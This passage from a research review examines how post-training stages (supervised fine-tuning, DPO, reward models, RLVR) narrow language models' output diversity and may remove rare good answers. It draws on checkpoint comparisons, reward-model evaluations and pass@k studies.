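The likely source is a small imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the people who labelled the data chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn such imbalances into general rules. All four reward models they tested learned from the same preference dataset, so the four results aren't independent.

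The result on vagueness may matter for novelty, although novelty was not one of the five features. A new hypothesis usually makes one specific claim, and these reward models tended to score a broad survey of non-specific claims higher. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) comes closer to measuring familiarity. It gave ten reward models single tokens as replies to prompts about the "best", "greatest" or "worst" thing. All ten models scored more frequent words higher on the "best" prompt, and seven did so on the "worst" prompt. The pattern remained after controlling for how positive the words were. Clearer organisation of familiar answers can't explain this bias, because single words have no organisation, but the scores may not carry over to whole arguments.

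### When several answers are about equally good

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that different language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8, measured by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

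Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 similarity threshold. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of time metaphors, 80.5% of answers used the river, and many other images appeared rarely.

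*Artificial Hivemind* also compared automated scores with human ratings, a part of the paper that Schaeffer and colleagues did not re-examine. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human judgements for each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four language-model judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave the answers. All three kinds of score agreed less with people on answers that people had rated about equally and on answers they disagreed about.

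Some of this drop would occur for any imperfect scorer. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.5 with average human ratings. In a subset of answers whose ratings are half as spread out, the correlation would fall to about 0.28, even though the reward model is as noisy as before. Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they selected the subsets in other ways, but the correlation would fall in any set of similarly rated answers.

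The finding still matters for training with a weak KL penalty. If people rate two answers equally but the reward model doesn't, training can nearly eliminate one of them for no reason that a person would recognise. The data don't show that the reward model usually scores the unusual answer lower.

### Tracing the lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the source of a repeated pattern in stories written by language models. They gave five plain prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name roughly 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

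Only the Allen Institute's model, from the OLMo 3 family, has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in its post-training data, of which just 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from stage to stage:

| Training stage | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

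The tracing shows that the pattern was more concentrated in the preference data than in the fine-tuning data, and that the model can't simply be copying the most common stories it was trained on. It doesn't show that raters preferred stories with lighthouses, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answer where the data contained both a chosen and a rejected one. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the preference labels would not have trained the model to favour lighthouses. The later datasets may also include more stories by other language models that already wrote about lighthouses often.

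Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, call this "an end-to-end attribution", but Hamilton and Mimno claim less and leave the cause open. One test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, train again and see whether the name Elias disappears.

They guess that training steers the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and towards the safest material that remains. If they are right, the lighthouse is a direct example of harm reduction narrowing harmless work.

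### Reward models against expert judgement

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests the top of the quality range in creative writing fairly directly. Trained annotators scored texts in English and Chinese from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs of texts, screened for errors and large differences in length. At least two of three annotators agreed on the better text in each pair. In English, the median score was 3 for chosen texts and 2 for rejected ones.

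Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score, picked the better of two texts 52.7% of the time on average. Three others, which write out their reasoning first, ranged from 50% to 82%, though the 82% comes from one model in English. With accuracy near 50%, the standard scores contain almost no information about creative quality, so an original text is about as likely to gain from them as to lose. The paper also reports much lower accuracy for two English results, 34% on fiction and 22% on scripts, but these may be unreliable because it prints nearly identical figures in every genre for two different reward models, which looks like a copying error.

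Reward models judge writing better when they are trained on better judgements. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) also found that existing reward models performed close to chance at judging writing quality, while models trained on professional editors' changes did better and agreed with other professionals. In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on Reddit votes beat language models without that training, but still disagreed with people on about 40% of pairs of newly generated stories.

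General-purpose language models are unreliable substitutes for literary judges. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a language-model judge strongly favoured AI-written stories over human ones, unlike human raters. The wording of the question matters too. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two texts was "more creative", one fine-tuned model chose a word-scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time, rewarding strangeness whether or not the text made sense.

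**Research ideas.** Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the problems in recent preprints, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the results. On 5,000 pairs of ideas, the best general reward model matched a scientist's view of which was more novel 49% of the time, and of which was more likely to be true 55% of the time. Reward models that the researchers trained on the scientists' ratings reached 62% to 69% in biology and social science, while conference reviewers agreed with one another on 61% of similar comparisons. General reward models therefore fail to capture part of expert taste that a model can learn.

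A reward model that learned expert taste would still be biased towards the familiar, because the scientists were too. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even when Bao and colleagues held the rated novelty, feasibility and probability of being true constant. This controls for quality better than matching on correctness does, although familiarity may have influenced those ratings too. An idea's rated probability of being true predicted willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as strongly as its novelty did. That is sensible for someone deciding what to work on next, but a reward model trained on such choices would favour ideas that seem likely to be true over novel ones.

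A different problem with language-model judges is that they avoid extreme scores. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,381 expert-written ideas, on which models mostly gave novelty scores of 3 or 4 out of 5. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that newer models still almost never identified the most novel ideas. If a brilliant idea and a decent one both get a 4, the brilliant one gets no extra reward.

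LLM judges can also overrate ordinary ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel and favoured them over questions from published papers, while domain experts preferred the published ones. An answer gains probability only by outscoring a kind of average over its competitors, so inflated scores for ordinary ideas make it harder for a new idea to gain probability. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) also found that small changes to a judge's prompt could swing its accuracy.

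Automatic graders do better on proofs, where correctness is less a matter of taste. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a grader given a reference solution and marking guidelines as a reasonable substitute for experts, though its main results still rely on human grading. Without such help, graders use a narrower range of scores. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference gave the weakest proofs 1.7 points too many on average, and gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than a grader with a reference did.

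*QEDBENCH* (2026) contains the clearest example of a model marking down work for being unusual. One problem asked for a proof of a partly false statement. Some solvers gave a counterexample, and language-model judges took marks off. One judge called the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but deducted points because the question probably expected a proof. On another false statement, nearly every judge gave 90% or more to solvers who had invented algebraic facts to "prove" it. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often a correct but unexpected answer loses marks.

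### Errors at the top cost the most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much a scoring error costs depending on where in the quality range it falls. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model assigns the same range of scores but may put answers in the wrong order. Let $g(u)$ be the true quality of the answer that receives score $u$. After ideal training, average true quality is

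$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

The exponential gives high scores most of the weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores accounts for 63% of the result and the bottom half for less than 1%. In the calculations, a reward model that reversed the order of the best answers looked adequate while the trained model stayed close to its starting point. The results collapsed as the trained model moved further away. A reward model that ranked only the top tenth correctly came close to the best possible result with moderate training.

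A reward model can therefore be very good at spotting harmful or mistaken answers and still misjudge excellent ones. *Beyond Correctness* notes that reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks of RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and instruction-following. A developer could infer little from that figure alone about how training would affect the best answers.

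Higher accuracy on pairs may not be enough either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before choosing between pieces of creative writing were more accurate on fixed pairs but gave the worse training signal. The paper measured success with another learned model, so this doesn't establish that human readers would have agreed.

Scoring errors also affect best-of-N sampling. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores follow two bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and spreads $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, extra samples help at first and then hurt. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

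$$n^* = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.3, the threshold is about 260 samples. Beyond that, drawing more samples makes a rare correct answer more likely to appear but less likely to be selected.

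## Comparing models before and after each training stage

Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before preference training, could also narrow a model's answers. Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. Researchers can draw many answers from each checkpoint to see when the answers become alike. In the most detailed comparison of this kind, most of the loss in variety happened during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then removed between 4% and 23% of the base model's variety, depending on the training data. Some of the answers lost at each stage were wrong.

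### Early comparisons

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compares SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following, using two base models. It measures how much answers to the same input differ (per-input diversity) and how much answers to different inputs differ (cross-input diversity). A model with low cross-input diversity writes in much the same way whatever the request. Slides by Kirk and Mediratta list three measures, which compare the answers' wording, their content, and whether they contradict or imply one another.

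Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made outputs less diverse than SFT did. The RLHF models also did better on inputs unlike their training data, so they describe a tradeoff between diversity and generalisation. The loss of diversity may depend on the task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found it in summaries but saw no meaningful difference in instruction following. RLHF starts from an SFT model, so this comparison isolates the preference step, but it can't measure how much diversity SFT had already removed.

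*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) followed a series of models through each training stage under controlled conditions. It separated the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Gwern's wedding-party example depended on a similar distinction.

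Later summaries of this early work differ on which training stage was responsible. Researchers attributed the effect to the reward step in creative tasks, DPO in storytelling and SFT in reasoning. They studied different models trained on different data, so the disagreement could come from the data as easily as from the methods.

### One base model, three lines of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, compares 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. The tasks include summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics.

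The checkpoints belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They were trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models, then with DPO and RLVR. Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT data consisted of about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, and different versions used different rewards.

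To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the distance between all pairs of answers to the same prompt. This average was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

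| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's SFT figure reflects two rounds of SFT, because that stage started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and not from the base model. The Think checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT, on broader data, restored some of that variety and reduced the loss to 38%.

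DPO, the preference-training stage in these lines, also affected them differently. It removed about 11% of the diversity that remained after SFT in the Think line and 37% in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from the Think line because little was left to remove. Since these percentages are already shares of what remained, they fit that explanation only if answers to a prompt can't get much more alike than the Think line's already were. The preference data could also explain the difference, since the Instruct line's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. One run of each line isn't enough to separate these two explanations.

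The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 53% of the base model's variety in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 63% in predicting what a program will output. In stories, SFT removed 49% and DPO then removed only 9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased variety by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

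For the stories, too, the measured change in diversity depends on the measure. After training, the Think model's stories were far more varied in wording but much more similar in meaning. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 entirely different stories, compared with 2.6 for either final model. A language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

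RL-Zero was trained without a KL penalty, which in theory should concentrate outputs the most. Its 93% is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of the RL-Zero models had changed little from their base model and would naturally be about as varied. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

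Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their written reasoning, to test whether it was making the outputs so similar. They conclude that variety did not recover on any task, but their figures support this only on most tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average distance for the final Think model doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. A judge preferred these summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2% with reasoning, so much of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries.

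### How much of the lost variety was errors

A model that stops making mistakes will usually produce less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice, once among all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once among the correct ones alone ($D_c$). If only errors had disappeared, $D_c$ would stay the same. The share of the loss that reflects real narrowing among correct answers is

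$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions such as format requirements, $D_a$ fell from 0.349 to 0.196 in the Think line and $D_c$ fell from 0.333 to 0.187. The share is therefore about 95%, although the text of the paper gives 83%. The text and the paper's detailed results also disagree on other tasks:

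| Task | Real narrowing, as stated in the text | Recalculated from the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three mathematics sets | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% | about 10% |

By either calculation, more than half the loss in mathematics and in following instructions was real narrowing. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems with 16 attempts at each, so at most 23 problems could have the two correct answers that $D_c$ requires. The base model did far better on MBPP, so its low HumanEval score may partly reflect badly formatted code.

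The comparison is biased on every task because each model's $D_c$ comes from the problems it solved at least twice. A trained model solves more of the hard problems, and correct answers to hard problems may vary more or less than those to easy ones. On IFEval, poor answers can also count as correct, such as a rambling reply that happens to meet a word limit, so some of the "real narrowing" there may still be the removal of bad answers.

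Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring anything, so two solutions that reach the same result by different routes may look alike. A model could still use an unusual proof strategy in its reasoning without affecting these figures.

### What sixteen attempts could still find

Variety is useful in problem solving if it helps at least one attempt succeed. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The table shows Karouzos and colleagues' pass@16 results before and after DPO, which give a rough test of whether preference training left models unable to produce correct answers they could produce before.

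| Task | Base | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, after DPO | Think, after SFT | Think, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 75.6 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| Geometry | 50.3 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| MBPP | 54.0 | 54.8 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 52.8 |
| HumanEval | 14.0 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 |
| Predicting program output | 61.0 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| IFEval | 74.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
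| TruthfulQA | 28.5 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 21.5 | 13.8 |

DPO lowered pass@16 in 11 of these 14 comparisons. In six of the 11, the drop was under two points, which could easily be chance. Some of the larger drops came with lower single-attempt accuracy. In geometry, for instance, the Instruct model's single-attempt accuracy fell from 26.5% to 23.0% during DPO, so the model became worse at geometry as well as less varied. Reinforcement learning later raised its geometry pass@16 to 63.3%, above the level after SFT.

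On nearly every task, the final models solved at least as many problems in 16 attempts as the base model did. The clear exception is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Single-attempt accuracy fell only slightly, from 10.0% for the base model to between 8% and 9% for the final models, but the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell by nearly a third, from 28.5% to about 19.5%. The trained models gained less from repeated attempts, presumably because they repeat the same misconception.

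Repeated sampling also helps when users can't check the answers, because they can take the most common one. Majority voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time and couldn't gain more than 7 points, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared two models with about 49% accuracy in algebra. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 points for a Think model without its reasoning. The Think model's correct answers were about half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

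The difference more likely arose because the Think model repeated the same mistakes than because of the variety of correct answers, which is the explanation Karouzos and colleagues give. A vote counts only final results, so ten different correct solutions get the same number of votes as ten identical ones. Voting works when the model's correct answers agree and its mistakes are scattered.

All these figures come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models. Six of the benchmarks, including algebra, geometry and HumanEval, partly overlapped with the post-training data, so some of the drops on them may come from models repeating memorised answers. Memorisation can't explain the drops on TruthfulQA, which had no measurable overlap.

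### More good answers in a small sample

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It measured diversity only among outputs that met a quality threshold.

Researchers rewrote 108 competition programming problems as open-ended tasks that described the input but not what to compute from it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on any test, so no language model had to judge whether they were alike. The models were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with about 7 or 70 billion parameters, after various kinds of post-training.

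By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than models with SFT alone. Most of the advantage came from models trained with reinforcement learning, and the small difference between DPO and SFT could be due to chance. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more. They scored higher on the overall measure because they wrote many more valid programs.

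Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 12 are valid, and 10 of those are distinct. After preference training, it writes another 32, of which 24 are valid, and 15 of those are distinct. A larger share of the valid programs are now duplicates, but the user gets five more distinct valid programs. The finding is therefore compatible with the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues measured among correct answers, since they divide by the number of correct answers and the other group divides by the number of samples.

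The advantage may not last in a larger sample. When nearly all of a model's programs are valid, more samples help only if they include new valid programs, and a model that repeats itself will run out of these sooner. Shypula and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether some kinds of model run out faster than others.

The published formula for comparing pairs of programs counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so a model that wrote 16 copies of one valid program and 16 broken ones would score about 0.52 out of 1. Some of the measured advantage may come from such mixed pairs.

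In a second test, a language model judged the quality and similarity of stories written from 100 prompts. Preference-tuned models wrote more similar stories, but they scored higher once the measure took quality into account. Neither test gave much weight to excellence. In the first, a program only had to run, and in the second, the ratings were limited by language models' weaknesses as literary critics.

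Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, for the view that the loss of diversity is "just quality control". One analysis in that paper sorts answers to a question by whether they say yes, say no or present both sides. "Overton pluralism" refers to the last kind of answer, which covers the range of reasonable views. Comparing answers with each other can miss this variety within a single answer. If half of a base model's answers say yes and half say no, they look varied. If every answer from the trained model presents both sides, the answers look nearly identical, but a reader who sees only one of them learns more than from a single yes or no answer.

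For rare valuable outputs, this defence works only if the combined answer includes the rare idea. An answer that lists the three most common views of a problem leaves out a view that appears once in a thousand samples, and it may replace an unusual answer that would have argued for that view at length.

### Sameness in the base model

If most of the variety disappears at SFT, either SFT removes it or the base model already strongly favoured certain outputs, and this shows once it starts to act as an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues for the second explanation.

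The first comparison used the 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, with 50 answers per prompt drawn from four models in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families after each stage of post-training. Answers were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more similar. The prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT nearly always had the most uniform answers after later stages too. The comparison excluded base models because they don't reliably answer requests.

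Fortier and colleagues then gave three base models sentence openings to complete, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions were fairly varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, without any further training, 87% of Llama 3.1's completions compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief. The most common image was less dominant for the other four topics. For hope, it appeared in about a third of completions.

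In a third experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 1,000 examples and added a single metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it was the sixth most common, its share stayed between 1% and 12%. Food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, did not appear. The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it.

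That conclusion is too strong, because in a further test the model learned an implausible metaphor from just five to seven copies. Real training sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat an image that often. Still, the base-model experiment shows that a drop in variety after SFT need not mean the model has lost anything. Some of the drop may come from asking an assistant for its answer instead of letting a text predictor continue a document. The base model can still do both, so someone looking for an unusual metaphor could leave out the helpful opening.

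Skobelev and colleagues add that SFT doesn't always leave a model too uniform. They measure uniformity by the collision probability, which is the chance that two answers to the same prompt match:

$$C(q) = \sum_y q(y)^2$$

They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people whose answers it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. For long answers, they use expected similarity instead of collision probability.

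On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs varied more than human programmers' did. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that if $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ the model's, their collision probabilities can't differ by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore become about as varied as they are. This would explain the steep loss of variety in the Think line, whose examples came from only two models.

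Post-training concentrates a model's answers and also changes which ones are likely. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, though the average difference was small. The post-trained models' most likely answers matched human responses less often than the base models' did, which would not have happened if training had only made the models more certain of the answers they already ranked highest. Such changes are one reason raising the temperature can't recover the base model's distribution.

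### Whether the missing answers are available on request

A model may still give an answer when instructed to, even after that answer has vanished from its default replies. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested this by training models to favour one side of everyday decisions on which people differ, such as a choice between individual and collective interests, and at intervals telling them to answer from the other side. The study used SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

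As training continued, the favoured side became the default and the models became worse at taking the other side when told to. With a weaker KL penalty, they lost more of this ability. In most failures, the models could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view. They seldom refused. When Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned them on recognition questions alone, much of the ability returned, while the default stayed mostly the same.

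Training made the opposing answers less likely and then hard to reach, but it did not erase them. The models could often still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions. Real preference data is far less one-sided than the data used here. The requested view was easy to name, but nobody can ask a model for a particular new hypothesis before knowing what it is, so instructions are less useful for recovering an original idea than for recovering an unpopular opinion.

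### Outputs rarer than one in sixteen

These comparisons show that post-training usually makes a model's typical answers more alike, that much of the change can occur before preference training, and that the size of each stage's effect depends on the data. They provide much less evidence about rare outputs. An answer that a model gives once in 1,000 draws has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 draws. An answer that doesn't appear in 16 draws could still have a true rate as high as 17%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

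Pooling answers across prompts helps somewhat. If a kind of output never appears in 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, its average rate is probably below about one in 2,700. Researchers could therefore estimate how often a model produces, say, a publishable story by having readers pick out the publishable ones, but none of these studies did so.

The sampling settings also make rare outputs even less likely. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, at which a token that was 100 times less likely than the top token becomes over 2,000 times less likely. They also followed the common practice of sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so an answer that depended on any other token could never appear, however many samples they drew. They checked that the base model's average variety was only 11% lower under these settings than under its recommended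 ones, but that check, too, concerns typical answers.

Larger samples would not solve the problem if researchers still measured average similarity. If training eliminates an answer that used to appear once in 1,000 draws and redistributes its probability proportionally among the other answers, the collision probability rises by only about 0.2%. That change would be too small to distinguish from noise in any of these experiments.

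A measure of variety can also give nearly the same result for opposite outcomes. In the earlier three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, either the brilliant answer or the ordinary one ended up with almost all the probability, depending on how the reward model scored the brilliant one. The measured variety would fall almost to zero in both cases.

Pass@k avoids this difficulty because it measures whether at least one of k samples is a good answer, and k can be much larger than 16. Researchers have drawn hundreds of samples per problem mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check every answer.

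## Problems with checkable answers: rare correct solutions and new proofs

Mathematics and programming offer the cleanest test of whether training removes rare good outputs. Because a computer checks the answers, researchers can sample thousands per problem and count the problems a model solves before and after training. In most of these experiments, the trained model no longer solves some problems that it used to solve occasionally, but it solves others for the first time. The losses and gains are often similar in number, so the share of problems solved at least once usually changes by only a few percentage points.

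### Evidence on preference training itself

Nearly all of this work concerns RLVR, and the few results for preference training come from small samples. On Olmo 3, DPO slightly lowered the share of problems solved in 16 attempts on most tasks. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models for logical reasoning that a program can check, found a small change in the other direction. Its 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 others were solved only by the DPO model and 8 only by the SFT model. If DPO had no overall effect, an imbalance that large would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons. But the published rates are based on about four attempts per problem, far too few to detect a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts.

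*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured the coverage of DPO models on GSM8K and HumanEval at several temperatures. For most sample counts, standard DPO did best at a temperature of 0.5, half the training temperature. Since lowering the temperature makes answers more alike, much of the extra variety at a temperature of 1 was probably errors. This result helps in choosing how to sample from a DPO model, but it doesn't show which solutions DPO removed.

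Evidence from RLVR can fill part of the gap because RLHF uses much the same optimisation. When an RLVR model stops producing a correct solution, the cause must be the optimisation rather than the reward, because the solution would have earned full reward. RLHF could lose more rare valuable outputs than RLVR because its reward model makes mistakes. It could also lose fewer, because RLVR often uses a very weak KL penalty or none at all.

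### The crossover dispute

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues) began the dispute in April 2025. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did much better with one sample, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts per problem was about 9 percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version.

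The table shows results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B as GRPO training continues without a KL penalty. The figures are percentages of 821 competition problems that Yue and colleagues kept out of training.

| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Pass@256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps added 3 points of accuracy but lowered coverage by more than 4 points, so the amount of coverage lost depends heavily on when training stops.

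Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently overtake trained ones, but their comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms had mixed results. At 256 samples, three of the six trained models solved slightly more of the 821 problems than the base model did. On MATH500, an easier set, all six did.

Yue and colleagues also argue that RLVR is confined to what the base model could already do. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American high-school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published list of programming problems, the trained model failed on four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not. Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, and found that they resembled solutions the base model already tends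 to write. However, that test used only two problems, both chosen from a benchmark on which the base model already did well when given many attempts.

Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its coverage only slightly, so training had done more than make the model more confident in the same ranking of answers. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. In theory, a KL penalty should protect coverage, so either this one was too weak or other effects of the training run outweighed it.

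### How many crossovers are real

A visible crossover between pass@k curves can be noise. Neighbouring points on a curve come from the same samples, so a few unlucky problems can lower its whole right-hand side. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore applied a stricter test to the entire curve at once. To pass, a trained model had to be significantly ahead of its base model at some number of samples and significantly behind at a larger one. Of nine released RLVR models, tested with the response lengths that earlier work allowed, one narrowly passed, and none passed after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence, and all four curves visibly crossed, but three failed the test even before the correction.

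The test can miss a real loss. Yang estimates that one of these comparisons, with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem, had only about a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested. Adding problems raises that chance much more than adding samples per problem, because the loss comes from a small share of problems.

Response length matters as much as noise, since an attempt that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores zero. DeepScaleR, a released RLVR model with 1.5 billion parameters, started from a model already trained to imitate long worked solutions. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out on 31% of its attempts and DeepScaleR on 12%, and the curves did not cross. On the same 1,000 problems, they crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the crossing passed the test only at 32,000. The short limit had hidden a loss because it cut off more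 of the starting model's attempts.

The token limit also inflates the apparent gain in accuracy. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from changes in how many answers were finished within the limit. On problems chosen because the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

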